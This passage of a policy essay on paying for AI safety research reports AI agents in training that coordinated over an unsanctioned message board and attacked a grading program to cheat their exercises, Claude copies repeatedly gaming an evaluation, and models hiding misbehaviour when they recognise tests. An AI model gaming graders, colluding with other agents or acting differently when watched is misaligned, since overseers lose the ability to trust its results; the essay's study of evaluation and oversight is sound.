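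The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI then invited the team back twice in August, for a total of six days. The team took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. That is 400 times the maximum grant under the Researcher Access Program, so a university group with the same records could not have afforded the same analysis.

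OpenAI supplied two main sets of records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, including their raw reasoning. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The return visits mattered because they eventually gave the team a broader sample. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it couldn't tell how many agents had used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

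About 1,200 agents had used it, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had exercises that flaws in ExploitGym made impossible to solve as instructed. They looked for ways to cheat the program that marked their work, found each other, and began to share what they knew. The attack grew out of that search and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the marking program worked, rather than to steal answers.

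The agents divided up the work and helped one another in ways that a test of a single agent would not have revealed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that the team picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%, but even 15% implies a lot of organisation. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the others.

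The investigation explains much less about why the agents cooperated. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that they had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which could explain it. But the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI itself reports that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

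About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. The team had records of the attack but couldn't run experiments on the model, such as removing the coordinator's messages to see whether the other agents would still have cooperated.

The team of three also could not read all the transcripts themselves, since each often ran to millions of words or word fragments. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and some errors that went unnoticed for a while. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team noticed no lies in the analysis but doubts it would have caught any. The main figures are probably more reliable than the anecdotes about individual agents, because the team could more easily check counts against the original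 records.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

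Shortly before, METR had published its own idea of a full investigation. This would involve tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned remedy would work, and it could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. Six days was enough to describe the incident in detail, but finding its cause would have required the training records and a working copy of the model.

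### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place in the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Embedding evaluators is meant to address the weakness of testing only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become one of the evaluators.

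Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, which is hard to reconcile with the choice of Accenture.

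On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted there, doubts that six people can audit a frontier company, because he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The July investigation supports his doubt, since three people had trouble reading the records of a single incident.

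OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published principles for assessors, which include giving a company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
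| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Goodfire | The internal computations of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

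Apollo may be able to answer the kind of question that METR could not in August. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access will include data from training runs, with the models' reasoning and rewards, and it will be able to question versions of a model from partway through training. With this access, an evaluator can check whether training rewarded a bad habit and when the habit appeared, much as OpenAI's staff did with the goblins.

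Goodfire's work is the closest of the four to interpretability, but its main audience is OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work. The arrangement could easily improve OpenAI's models without adding much to public knowledge.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unflattering. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal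 limits Apollo's conclusions.

That right to describe its own limits is the best part of the agreement, because readers can at least tell whether researchers looked and found nothing or were unable to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right essential.

Critics have reasonably compared all this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (both in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent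 at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of each team. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support much of the criticism.

Employees also have to feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, approved interviews will produce less information than they should, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

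In September, Google signed the White House accord on outside auditing, but by the end of November it did not appear to have named an embedded evaluator.

### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone else can open an ordinary account and start testing, but may break a contract by doing so. OpenAI's terms of service, for example, ban customers from bypassing its safety measures or trying to discover the underlying components of its models, though much safety research consists of doing these things.

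The most likely penalty for a researcher is a ban. When the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of frames from well-known films, the company banned him, then banned him again after he opened a new account. A company loses almost nothing by banning a researcher, but the ban can end a study halfway because nobody else can supply the same closed model.

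A lawsuit or prosecution is less likely but much more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that, under a related part of the law, people don't commit a crime merely by using access they already have for a forbidden purpose. This makes it harder to prosecute someone for breaking terms of service. But a researcher who opens a second account after a ban is in a weaker position, since the company has plainly withdrawn permission. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers someone testing a chatbot for political bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

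Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. A company might argue that using a prompt to defeat a model's safeguards violates this ban. The argument is untested, but the risk of being sued over it may deter a graduate student.

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting it. The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, developers would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their rules for reporting flaws. The promise can't override criminal law, but it would weaken any prosecution for unauthorised access, because the company would have authorised the research.

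Under the technical part, independent bodies such as universities would vet researchers, and developers would not suspend the accounts of those who kept to the rules. Failing that, developers should explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues thought company access programmes were a poor substitute because these programmes let a company choose its own critics.

One objection to legal protection is that malicious users would claim to be researchers too. Someone caught asking a model for help with malware could say they were testing its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can judge afterwards. A person who used the malware, or never reported the flaw, would not be protected because they had broken the rules.

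This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, where the company has to decide quickly. To use invented figures, suppose a company suspends 200 real researchers and 10,000 misusers in a year, and all of them appeal as researchers. If reviewers restore 95% of the researchers and only 2% of the misusers, they let back 190 researchers and 200 misusers. If the company instead required a university to vouch for researchers in advance, and only 100 of the misusers could get that, the same reviewers would let back two misusers. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer outside vetting to appeals alone, but not a reason to reject the proposal.

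Companies have only partly adopted the proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI widened its existing protection for security researchers to mention "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research at the time, but kept the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith. Researchers whose findings embarrass a company, who most need protection, would therefore have to rely on that company's judgement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

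OpenAI has also opened a public channel for reporting dangerous model behaviour alongside ordinary software flaws, SecurityBrief UK reports. Researchers can use it without an invitation. For vulnerabilities in its systems, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks researchers to keep the details confidential while it works on a fix.

Lawmakers have done less, and no US federal law appears to give outside AI researchers a general safe harbour. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from section 1201, partly because it thought the main obstacle was account bans and terms of service, which it can't change. The EU's code of practice forbids retaliation, but only against evaluators whom a signatory has accepted. None of the three companies appears to have let an independent body decide which researchers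 keep their accounts.

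## Paying for results: prizes, purchase commitments, tax credits and procurement

Most of the grants described so far are push funding, which pays for research up front rather than for results. The Federation of American Scientists' memo on interpretability also recommends prizes, advance market commitments, tax credits and federal agencies acting as first buyers of interpretability tools. It further recommends that agencies prefer AI systems whose workings people understand better. Most of these incentives would pay only for something delivered. The memo doesn't propose amounts for them, and it acknowledges that some depend on a ranking that is hard to define.

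### Prizes

A prize is easiest to run when the judges can check entries with little effort, as they could in the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in open-source programs, so they knew the answers, and they could check each claim by running the program. In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is good evidence that the skill carried over to real software.

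The prizes came to $29.5 million. About $7 million of that was push funding, because DARPA gave it to seven small companies in advance so that they could afford to compete.

No US agency appears to have run an interpretability prize on this scale. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) would require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least one interpretability competition within 270 days of becoming law, and at least one on resistance to attack. Senators Maggie Hassan (D-NH) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced the bill in December 2025. Contestants could submit frameworks for interpreting models, models that are easier to interpret, or basic research.

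The bill authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. If the department split this evenly between two competitions and spent nothing on administration, each would have $5 million, about a sixth of what DARPA paid out. A team with a 20% chance of winning the whole $5 million could justify spending up to $1 million on its entry, which is less than the cap on a single AI Forge project.

Judging entries would also be much harder than checking whether a program crashes. The department would have to consider how far an entry advances broadly applicable principles, how useful it would be in high-risk settings, and how likely it is to create standards in government or industry. Two competent panels could easily choose different winners. The bill's definition of interpretability also includes understanding how a model's behaviour changes when its inputs change, which researchers can study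 with black-box access, so an entry might do well without explaining anything inside a model.

PolicySoup's *S. 3336 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the bill in committee in September 2026, and AIP's tracker entry, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, records no action after the bill's introduction. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Another Senate bill, S. 3809, would create a broader programme of AI prizes. CongressDocket's *Prize competitions for artificial intelligence research and development* lists interpretability as one of many eligible subjects, alongside health, agriculture and space, so the bill wouldn't guarantee any money for interpretability.

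### Advance market commitments

A prize usually pays once, whereas an advance market commitment pays for each unit of a product that buyers go on to use. The sponsor sets the price and the specification before the product exists. A firm that cares only about money will invest if

p × V > C

where p is its probability of success, V is the payment it would receive after production costs, and C is the cost of the research. If developing a tool costs $40 million and has a 20% chance of success, the promise must exceed $200 million. At exactly $200 million, the firm expects to receive 0.2 × $200 million, or $40 million, and only breaks even.

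In practice the promise would have to be larger. If the payment arrives after five years and investors want a 10% annual return on money spent at the start, $200 million becomes about $322 million. Even without the delay, a firm that sees only an 80% chance of the government paying would need $250 million. Such doubt would be reasonable in the United States, where the White House has twice asked Congress to halve the science agency's budget, so a sponsor would do better to set the money aside at the start.

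Competition also raises the payment a sponsor must promise, but it makes success more likely. Suppose five firms each have an independent 20% chance of success and would split the payment equally if more than one succeeded. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%, so the sponsor must promise about $297 million to cover the firms' combined costs of $200 million on average. If they all fail, the sponsor pays nothing.

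The best-known precedent is the $1.5 billion that Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed in 2009 to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the sponsors paid them an extra $3.50 a dose for an early share of the supply.

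The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder credited the vaccines bought under the programme with immunising 150 million children and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They noted that the pneumococcal vaccine had spread through poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK for vaccines they had already developed for richer markets. Some of the immunised children would have received the vaccine anyway, perhaps later, so the commitment itself saved fewer lives than the vaccines did.

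Both sides could be right, because the commitment mainly paid companies to build factories and sell at a low price. The commitment is therefore weak evidence that a promise of future sales can lead to a discovery. In interpretability, the discovery is the difficult part, and copying a finished software tool costs almost nothing.

A purchase commitment for interpretability would also need a clearly defined product to buy. A government could promise $2 million for each of the first 100 audits done with a tool that meets its specification, which would give a successful firm up to $200 million in revenue. The sponsors of the vaccine commitment could state how much of the disease a product had to cover, and trials could show whether it worked. Nobody could write an equally reliable specification for understanding a frontier model, especially years in advance.

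### Tax credits

A tax credit doesn't require the government to specify a result in advance, because it rewards spending on research regardless of what the research finds. The Federation suggests credits for AI companies that carry out or invest in interpretability research, and for businesses that adopt interpretable systems.

In the earlier example, a study costs 10 and is worth 4 to the developer. A 20% credit lowers the cost to 8, so the developer still wouldn't do the study. Among studies that cost 10, the credit changes the decision only for those worth between 8 and 10, which the developer was already close to doing. The credit would have to exceed 60% before the developer would do the study worth 4. A modest credit would therefore have the least effect on the research that companies neglect most, such as work that might embarrass them.

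A tax credit on all research spending would reward work already under way. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on interpretability, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $110 million. The government gives up $22 million in tax for $10 million of new research. If the credit covered only spending above last year's $100 million, the government would give up $2 million. The existing US research credit works roughly this way, by counting only spending above a base amount.

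If Congress created a tax credit for interpretability research, tax inspectors would have to decide what qualifies. A company could relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability research, or claim a large computing bill that served several purposes. Universities and non-profits pay little or no income tax, so they would benefit only if companies hired them. Congress could make the credit conditional on publication, which would at least let outsiders learn from the subsidised work.

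### The government as customer

A federal agency could buy an early interpretability tool before other customers want it. The Federation calls such an agency a "buyer of first resort". The agency would get to try the tool, and the supplier would get income and a demanding user. Unlike an advance market commitment, such a purchase helps only a firm that already has something to sell.

The agency would need to test the tool first, because some popular white-box tools added little in the auditing experiments. If the tool reads internal values, the agency's contract with the model's developer would also have to provide white-box access.

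The memo also recommends that agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, by counting the risks of a poorly understood system as part of its cost. For example, one supplier might bid $10 million and another $12 million for a system that is easier to inspect. If a serious failure would cost $50 million, and the agency estimates the chance of one at 10% for the first system and 4% for the second, the expected losses are $5 million and $2 million. Adding these to the bids makes the second cheaper, at $14 million against $15 million.

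The calculation is sensible, but its result depends entirely on the 10% and 4% figures, which nobody can yet derive from how interpretable a system is. A supplier might win the preference with a system that explains its answers fluently, but such explanations can be worth very little, as Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 shows. An agency could also end up with a simpler system that is well understood but makes more mistakes.

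Agencies could reduce this problem by paying for results that understanding a model should make possible. According to the memo, interpretability should help developers correct outdated facts in a model, remove memorised secrets and block jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), with less damage to its other abilities. A contract could pay a bonus if a supplier removed a specified secret and the model's other test scores fell by no more than 1%. The agency would have to try to recover the secret by rephrasing questions and fine-tuning the model, because a supplier could otherwise collect the bonus for a filter that only hides it. A supplier might still pass without understanding why its repair works.

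### What would count as success?

Funders who pay for a better understanding of AI systems have to decide how to recognise it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the field lacks widely accepted standards. Researchers judge one kind of method by how well it reconstructs a model's internal values and another by how much computing it saves, so the results are hard to compare. Researchers also haven't settled whether a mechanistic question has a single right answer. The Federation suggests that NIST, the US standards institute, could start developing common measures, but says this may be premature.

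A contest to find flaws planted in models has the advantage of an answer key, but it needs a large enough penalty for false alarms. Suppose two of ten models have flaws, and contestants win 10 points for each correct accusation and lose 1 for each false one. Someone who accuses all ten scores 12 without examining any of them. With a penalty of 3, the same contestant scores minus 4.

Contestants might also win by detecting traces of the planting, as blue teams could in the Schmidt Sciences competition. With millions of dollars at stake, a team could afford to train hundreds of flawed models for that purpose. The organisers could make this less profitable by using several independent teams to plant flaws and keeping their methods secret until the end. They could also pay extra for verified faults that nobody planted, since DARPA's contest showed that contestants can find those too.

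Funders can avoid planted flaws by paying for predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs. But contestants can score well without any understanding of how the model works. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a contestant can forecast a 90% chance of success every time. This gets a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.09, where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% every time gets 0.25.

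Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, with submissions open until 30 November 2026, had entrants write programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The programs used descriptions of the system and the question, without running the system on it. Accurate predictions would help anyone deciding whether to trust a model, but entrants need not use interpretability to make them.

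An interpretability method might appear to work when the researcher could have got the same information by asking the model. *Pando* (2026) therefore gives credit only for improvement over black-box methods, much as Schmidt Sciences required of its grantees. Each of its models follows a known decision tree, so the researchers know exactly what it should do. They also control whether a model has learned to explain itself truthfully, falsely or not at all. A sponsor could pay for improvement over black-box methods, but it would have to keep the comparison up to date, because otherwise a contestant could win by beating a weak method.

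Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* gives entrants models from an international AI mathematics competition. For each problem, entrants have to predict which of two models has passed checks of its reasoning and which relies on at least one misleading pattern. The patterns arose without anyone planting them, and the organisers found them by altering the problem and checking how the model responded.

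The initiative offers researchers the training reports of winning mathematics teams and up to 128 powerful GPUs, or more if the proposal is good enough. This support could be worth more to a university group than a small prize. The $2.2 million the initiative advertises belongs to the parent mathematics contest. Submissions closed on 25 October, and a workshop is due on 11 December.

This is closer to real use than most planted faults, but it allows shortcuts. A program could learn to recognise a model that often appears as the unreliable one. It could also repeat the organisers' own method of altering problems. That would be a good way to find unreliable answers, but it needs no access to the model's internals, so a sponsor of interpretability would not get the research it meant to pay for.

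Benchmarks for explanations are less mature. One common kind tests circuits, which are small sets of components that researchers think perform a particular task. Researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model with signals from other inputs and check whether the output stays much the same. But the replacement also disturbs the conditions in which the circuit normally works. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate circuits from four automated methods on four language tasks. A standard score was higher for the candidate with the worse behaviour in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. A sponsor who paid by that score would have paid the wrong team in those cases, even if nobody had cheated.

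*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a method's claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. According to the paper, none of the four common families of methods it considers meets all three conditions; sparse autoencoders, for example, fail on reproducibility.

### A contest that had to change its rules

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has tried paying for progress on a much narrower question. It wants methods that use a model's weights to estimate how the model would behave in rare situations, because a highly intelligent system might not reveal this behaviour in tests. The contest described in ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* starts with small networks whose weights are random. Entrants get a network's weights and have to estimate its average output over random inputs. They can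 do this by running the network many times and averaging the results, a black-box method called sampling, but ARC hopes that analysing the weights will give a better estimate for the same amount of computing.

Each program's score is its error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, with a minimum set for that share, and the lowest score wins. Before awarding the prizes for the best scores, the organisers rerun each team's chosen program on networks that nobody has seen, according to the contest page on its host platform, AIcrowd.

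In the first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the leading methods mostly used variations of sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to help methods that analyse the weights. They also banned all calculations outside the software that counts how much computation is used, which ARC had warned at the start was "definitely hackable".

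The change was reasonable for a contest with $150,000 in prizes over the two phases. The sampling results were also informative, because they showed how much white-box methods still needed to improve on deep networks. But a sponsor could not make such a change to a $200 million purchase commitment, because firms would have spent years working to the old specification.

The contest also affected what people published. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant, cites an entrant who checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The survey concludes that "score prizes reward silence". The leading entrants published nothing, and their submissions had such small errors that the submissions might partly have matched chance variation in the organisers' reference answers. The rerun on new networks should show whether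 they did. The organisers had not announced the first-phase results by early October, and the second phase was due to close on 17 October.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leave the awards to ARC's judgement and strongly encourage a written explanation. A bigger public prize could make payment conditional on publication, as DARPA did when it required its finalists to release their systems.

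AI systems make it cheaper to pursue high scores on clear measures. In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem in which a weak model trains a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong one's full ability, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The work cost about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method produced no statistically significant improvement in one of Anthropic's production models, and that the copies of Claude had repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. A sponsor who paid on the first score would have bought a method that worked on small models. Sponsors could sensibly hold back part of the payment until the method works on a larger, unfamiliar model.

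Martian, an AI company, announced a $1 million interpretability prize in December 2025 that partly addresses the lack of measures. Martian favours work on models that write code, because people can run the code to test an explanation, and it also wants better benchmarks. It does not appear to have announced a winner. Paying for better tests first makes sense because every larger payment for results would depend on them.

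### Disclosure as an incentive

In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legally requiring developers to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The requirement would cost the government very little and would work through reputation, because a developer that had to disclose that it did no such testing might lose customers or staff to one that did.

The incentive depends on what developers have to disclose. A useful disclosure would name the model version, the methods, the time spent and any faults that staff found. It would also include the results of using the same methods on models with planted flaws, so that readers could judge how much weight to give a finding of no faults. A buyer would learn almost nothing from a statement that a company "uses state-of-the-art interpretability methods".

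Disclosure could also put honest developers at a disadvantage. If one developer searches hard and reports a hidden fault, while another barely looks and reports none, the second may seem safer. Requiring both to publish how hard they searched, and giving auditors the power to check, would help. A company could still choose methods that rarely find anything, but its results on planted flaws would reveal this.

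The Federation thinks disclosure could help show which companies make enough effort, but doubts that it would be enough to rank them. Even without an exact ranking, disclosure could affect developers' reputations by showing customers which ones looked inside their models at all. Federal agencies could ask for this information in their contracts without waiting for Congress, and a supplier that gave a false answer would risk losing the contract.

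## The dispute over what to fund

Researchers who want more public support for research on frontier models disagree about what to fund. Some would put interpretability ahead of other safety research, while others think it already gets too much support. They also disagree about which resource is scarcest, whether companies or universities should do the work, and whether the results will make AI systems more powerful.

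### Does interpretability deserve priority?

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for giving this research priority. It describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he expected a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that would detect most kinds of fault in a model, to take another 5 to 10 years. He therefore wanted many more people to work on interpretability, and export controls on chips to gain a year or two for that work.

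Amodei doubts that tests of behaviour can replace such a scan, because a deceptive model would behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. He compares questioning a model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also hopes that developers who can see inside a model will be able to block jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one by one. By his own figures, much work remains. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he believes that even a small one may contain a billion or more, which would mean Anthropic had found at most 3%.

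Hendrycks and Hiscott replied the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and circuits. They argue that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, and that an explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, where accidents are most likely.

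They also point to the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different dataset, it responded most strongly to other kinds.
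- In 2023, DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. They worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should scale this work down and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one associated with honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison, as Amodei does.

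Their point about length is a good reason not to expect a complete explanation of a frontier model, but a partial one can still be useful. Anthropic's researchers didn't need to understand all of Claude to show that replacing Texas with California changed its answer. Representation engineering also requires white-box access, computing power and many of the same skills, so a funder can pay for all of these without deciding who is right.

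Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share Amodei's view. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but objects that people expect only black-box methods to be reliable against such deception. A search inside the model can also miss things, and nobody knows how much of a model they would have to understand to rule out deception. He doubts that either black-box methods or interpretability will become reliable enough for a superintelligent system. He would still include interpretability among several imperfect safeguards, because it may fail in different cases from the others.

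Suppose black-box tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a white-box test misses 50%. If the two fail independently, only 10% of deceptive models escape both, so adding even a mediocre white-box test halves the number missed. If the white-box test catches only models that the black-box tests also catch, 20% still escape. Funders should therefore care less about a tool's average success rate than about how often it finds problems that cheaper tools miss.

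One commenter on Nanda's post argued that black-box methods may look better in experiments than they would in practice. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers do with a model that has a planted fault, so the commercial model's outputs may reveal less. Another commenter questioned Nanda's preference for monitoring a model's written chain of thought, because future models may reason in a form that people can't read.

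By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. The team now tests its ideas on tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, the simple classifiers that AISI's blue team used on models it suspected of sandbagging.

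The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal numerical values associated with being tested, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them. Researchers who use this method have to check that the model misbehaves because it no longer recognises the test, not because the intervention has damaged it in some other way.

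*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that judging interpretability against black-box methods will eliminate research that produces understanding but no immediate advantage. DeepMind's team allows curiosity-driven exploration but aims to limit it to two weeks before looking for a task that would validate the findings. Two weeks may be enough time to notice something odd in a model, but is unlikely to be enough to work out how training produced it.

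### A test of the competing views in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for reading words out of the middle of a model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It works in three steps:

1. At a given layer ℓ and position t in the text, the model holds a list of numbers, h. The researchers calculate how a small change in those numbers would alter the final layer's values at that position and all later ones.
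2. They average the result over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one context and leaves the model's general tendencies.
3. To read a particular h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own procedure for turning final values into words. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

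Many of the words on these lists appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens detected "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the representations that the lens detected. When they replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French while the model was reading a Spanish passage, its answers identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The representation evidently controlled the model's answers about the language, but not its routine ability to write it.

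Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the finding. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists call it an important step towards interpretability, and Nanda, who works at a rival company, replicates some of the results on an open-weight model. The replication is better evidence than praise from commentators Anthropic chose.

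The Jacobian lens makes it hard to defend Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 claim that the returns from interpretability are "roughly nonexistent". But it falls far short of Amodei's scan. The representations it reads account for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's values. The basic lens misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and it produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. An auditor who doesn't find "trick" in the lens's output still can't rule out that the model intends to trick someone, which is the problem Nanda described. The lens detects words represented across many neurons, so it is arguably closer to the research Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to the research they criticize.

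Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Black-box tools performed best on the 56 models with planted behaviours, and three white-box tools failed to improve predictions about faults that nobody had planted. These results suggest that Anthropic's goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027 will be difficult to meet. Interpretability merits a substantial share of a safety research budget, but the evidence doesn't justify funding it ahead of other safety work.

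### What is scarcest?

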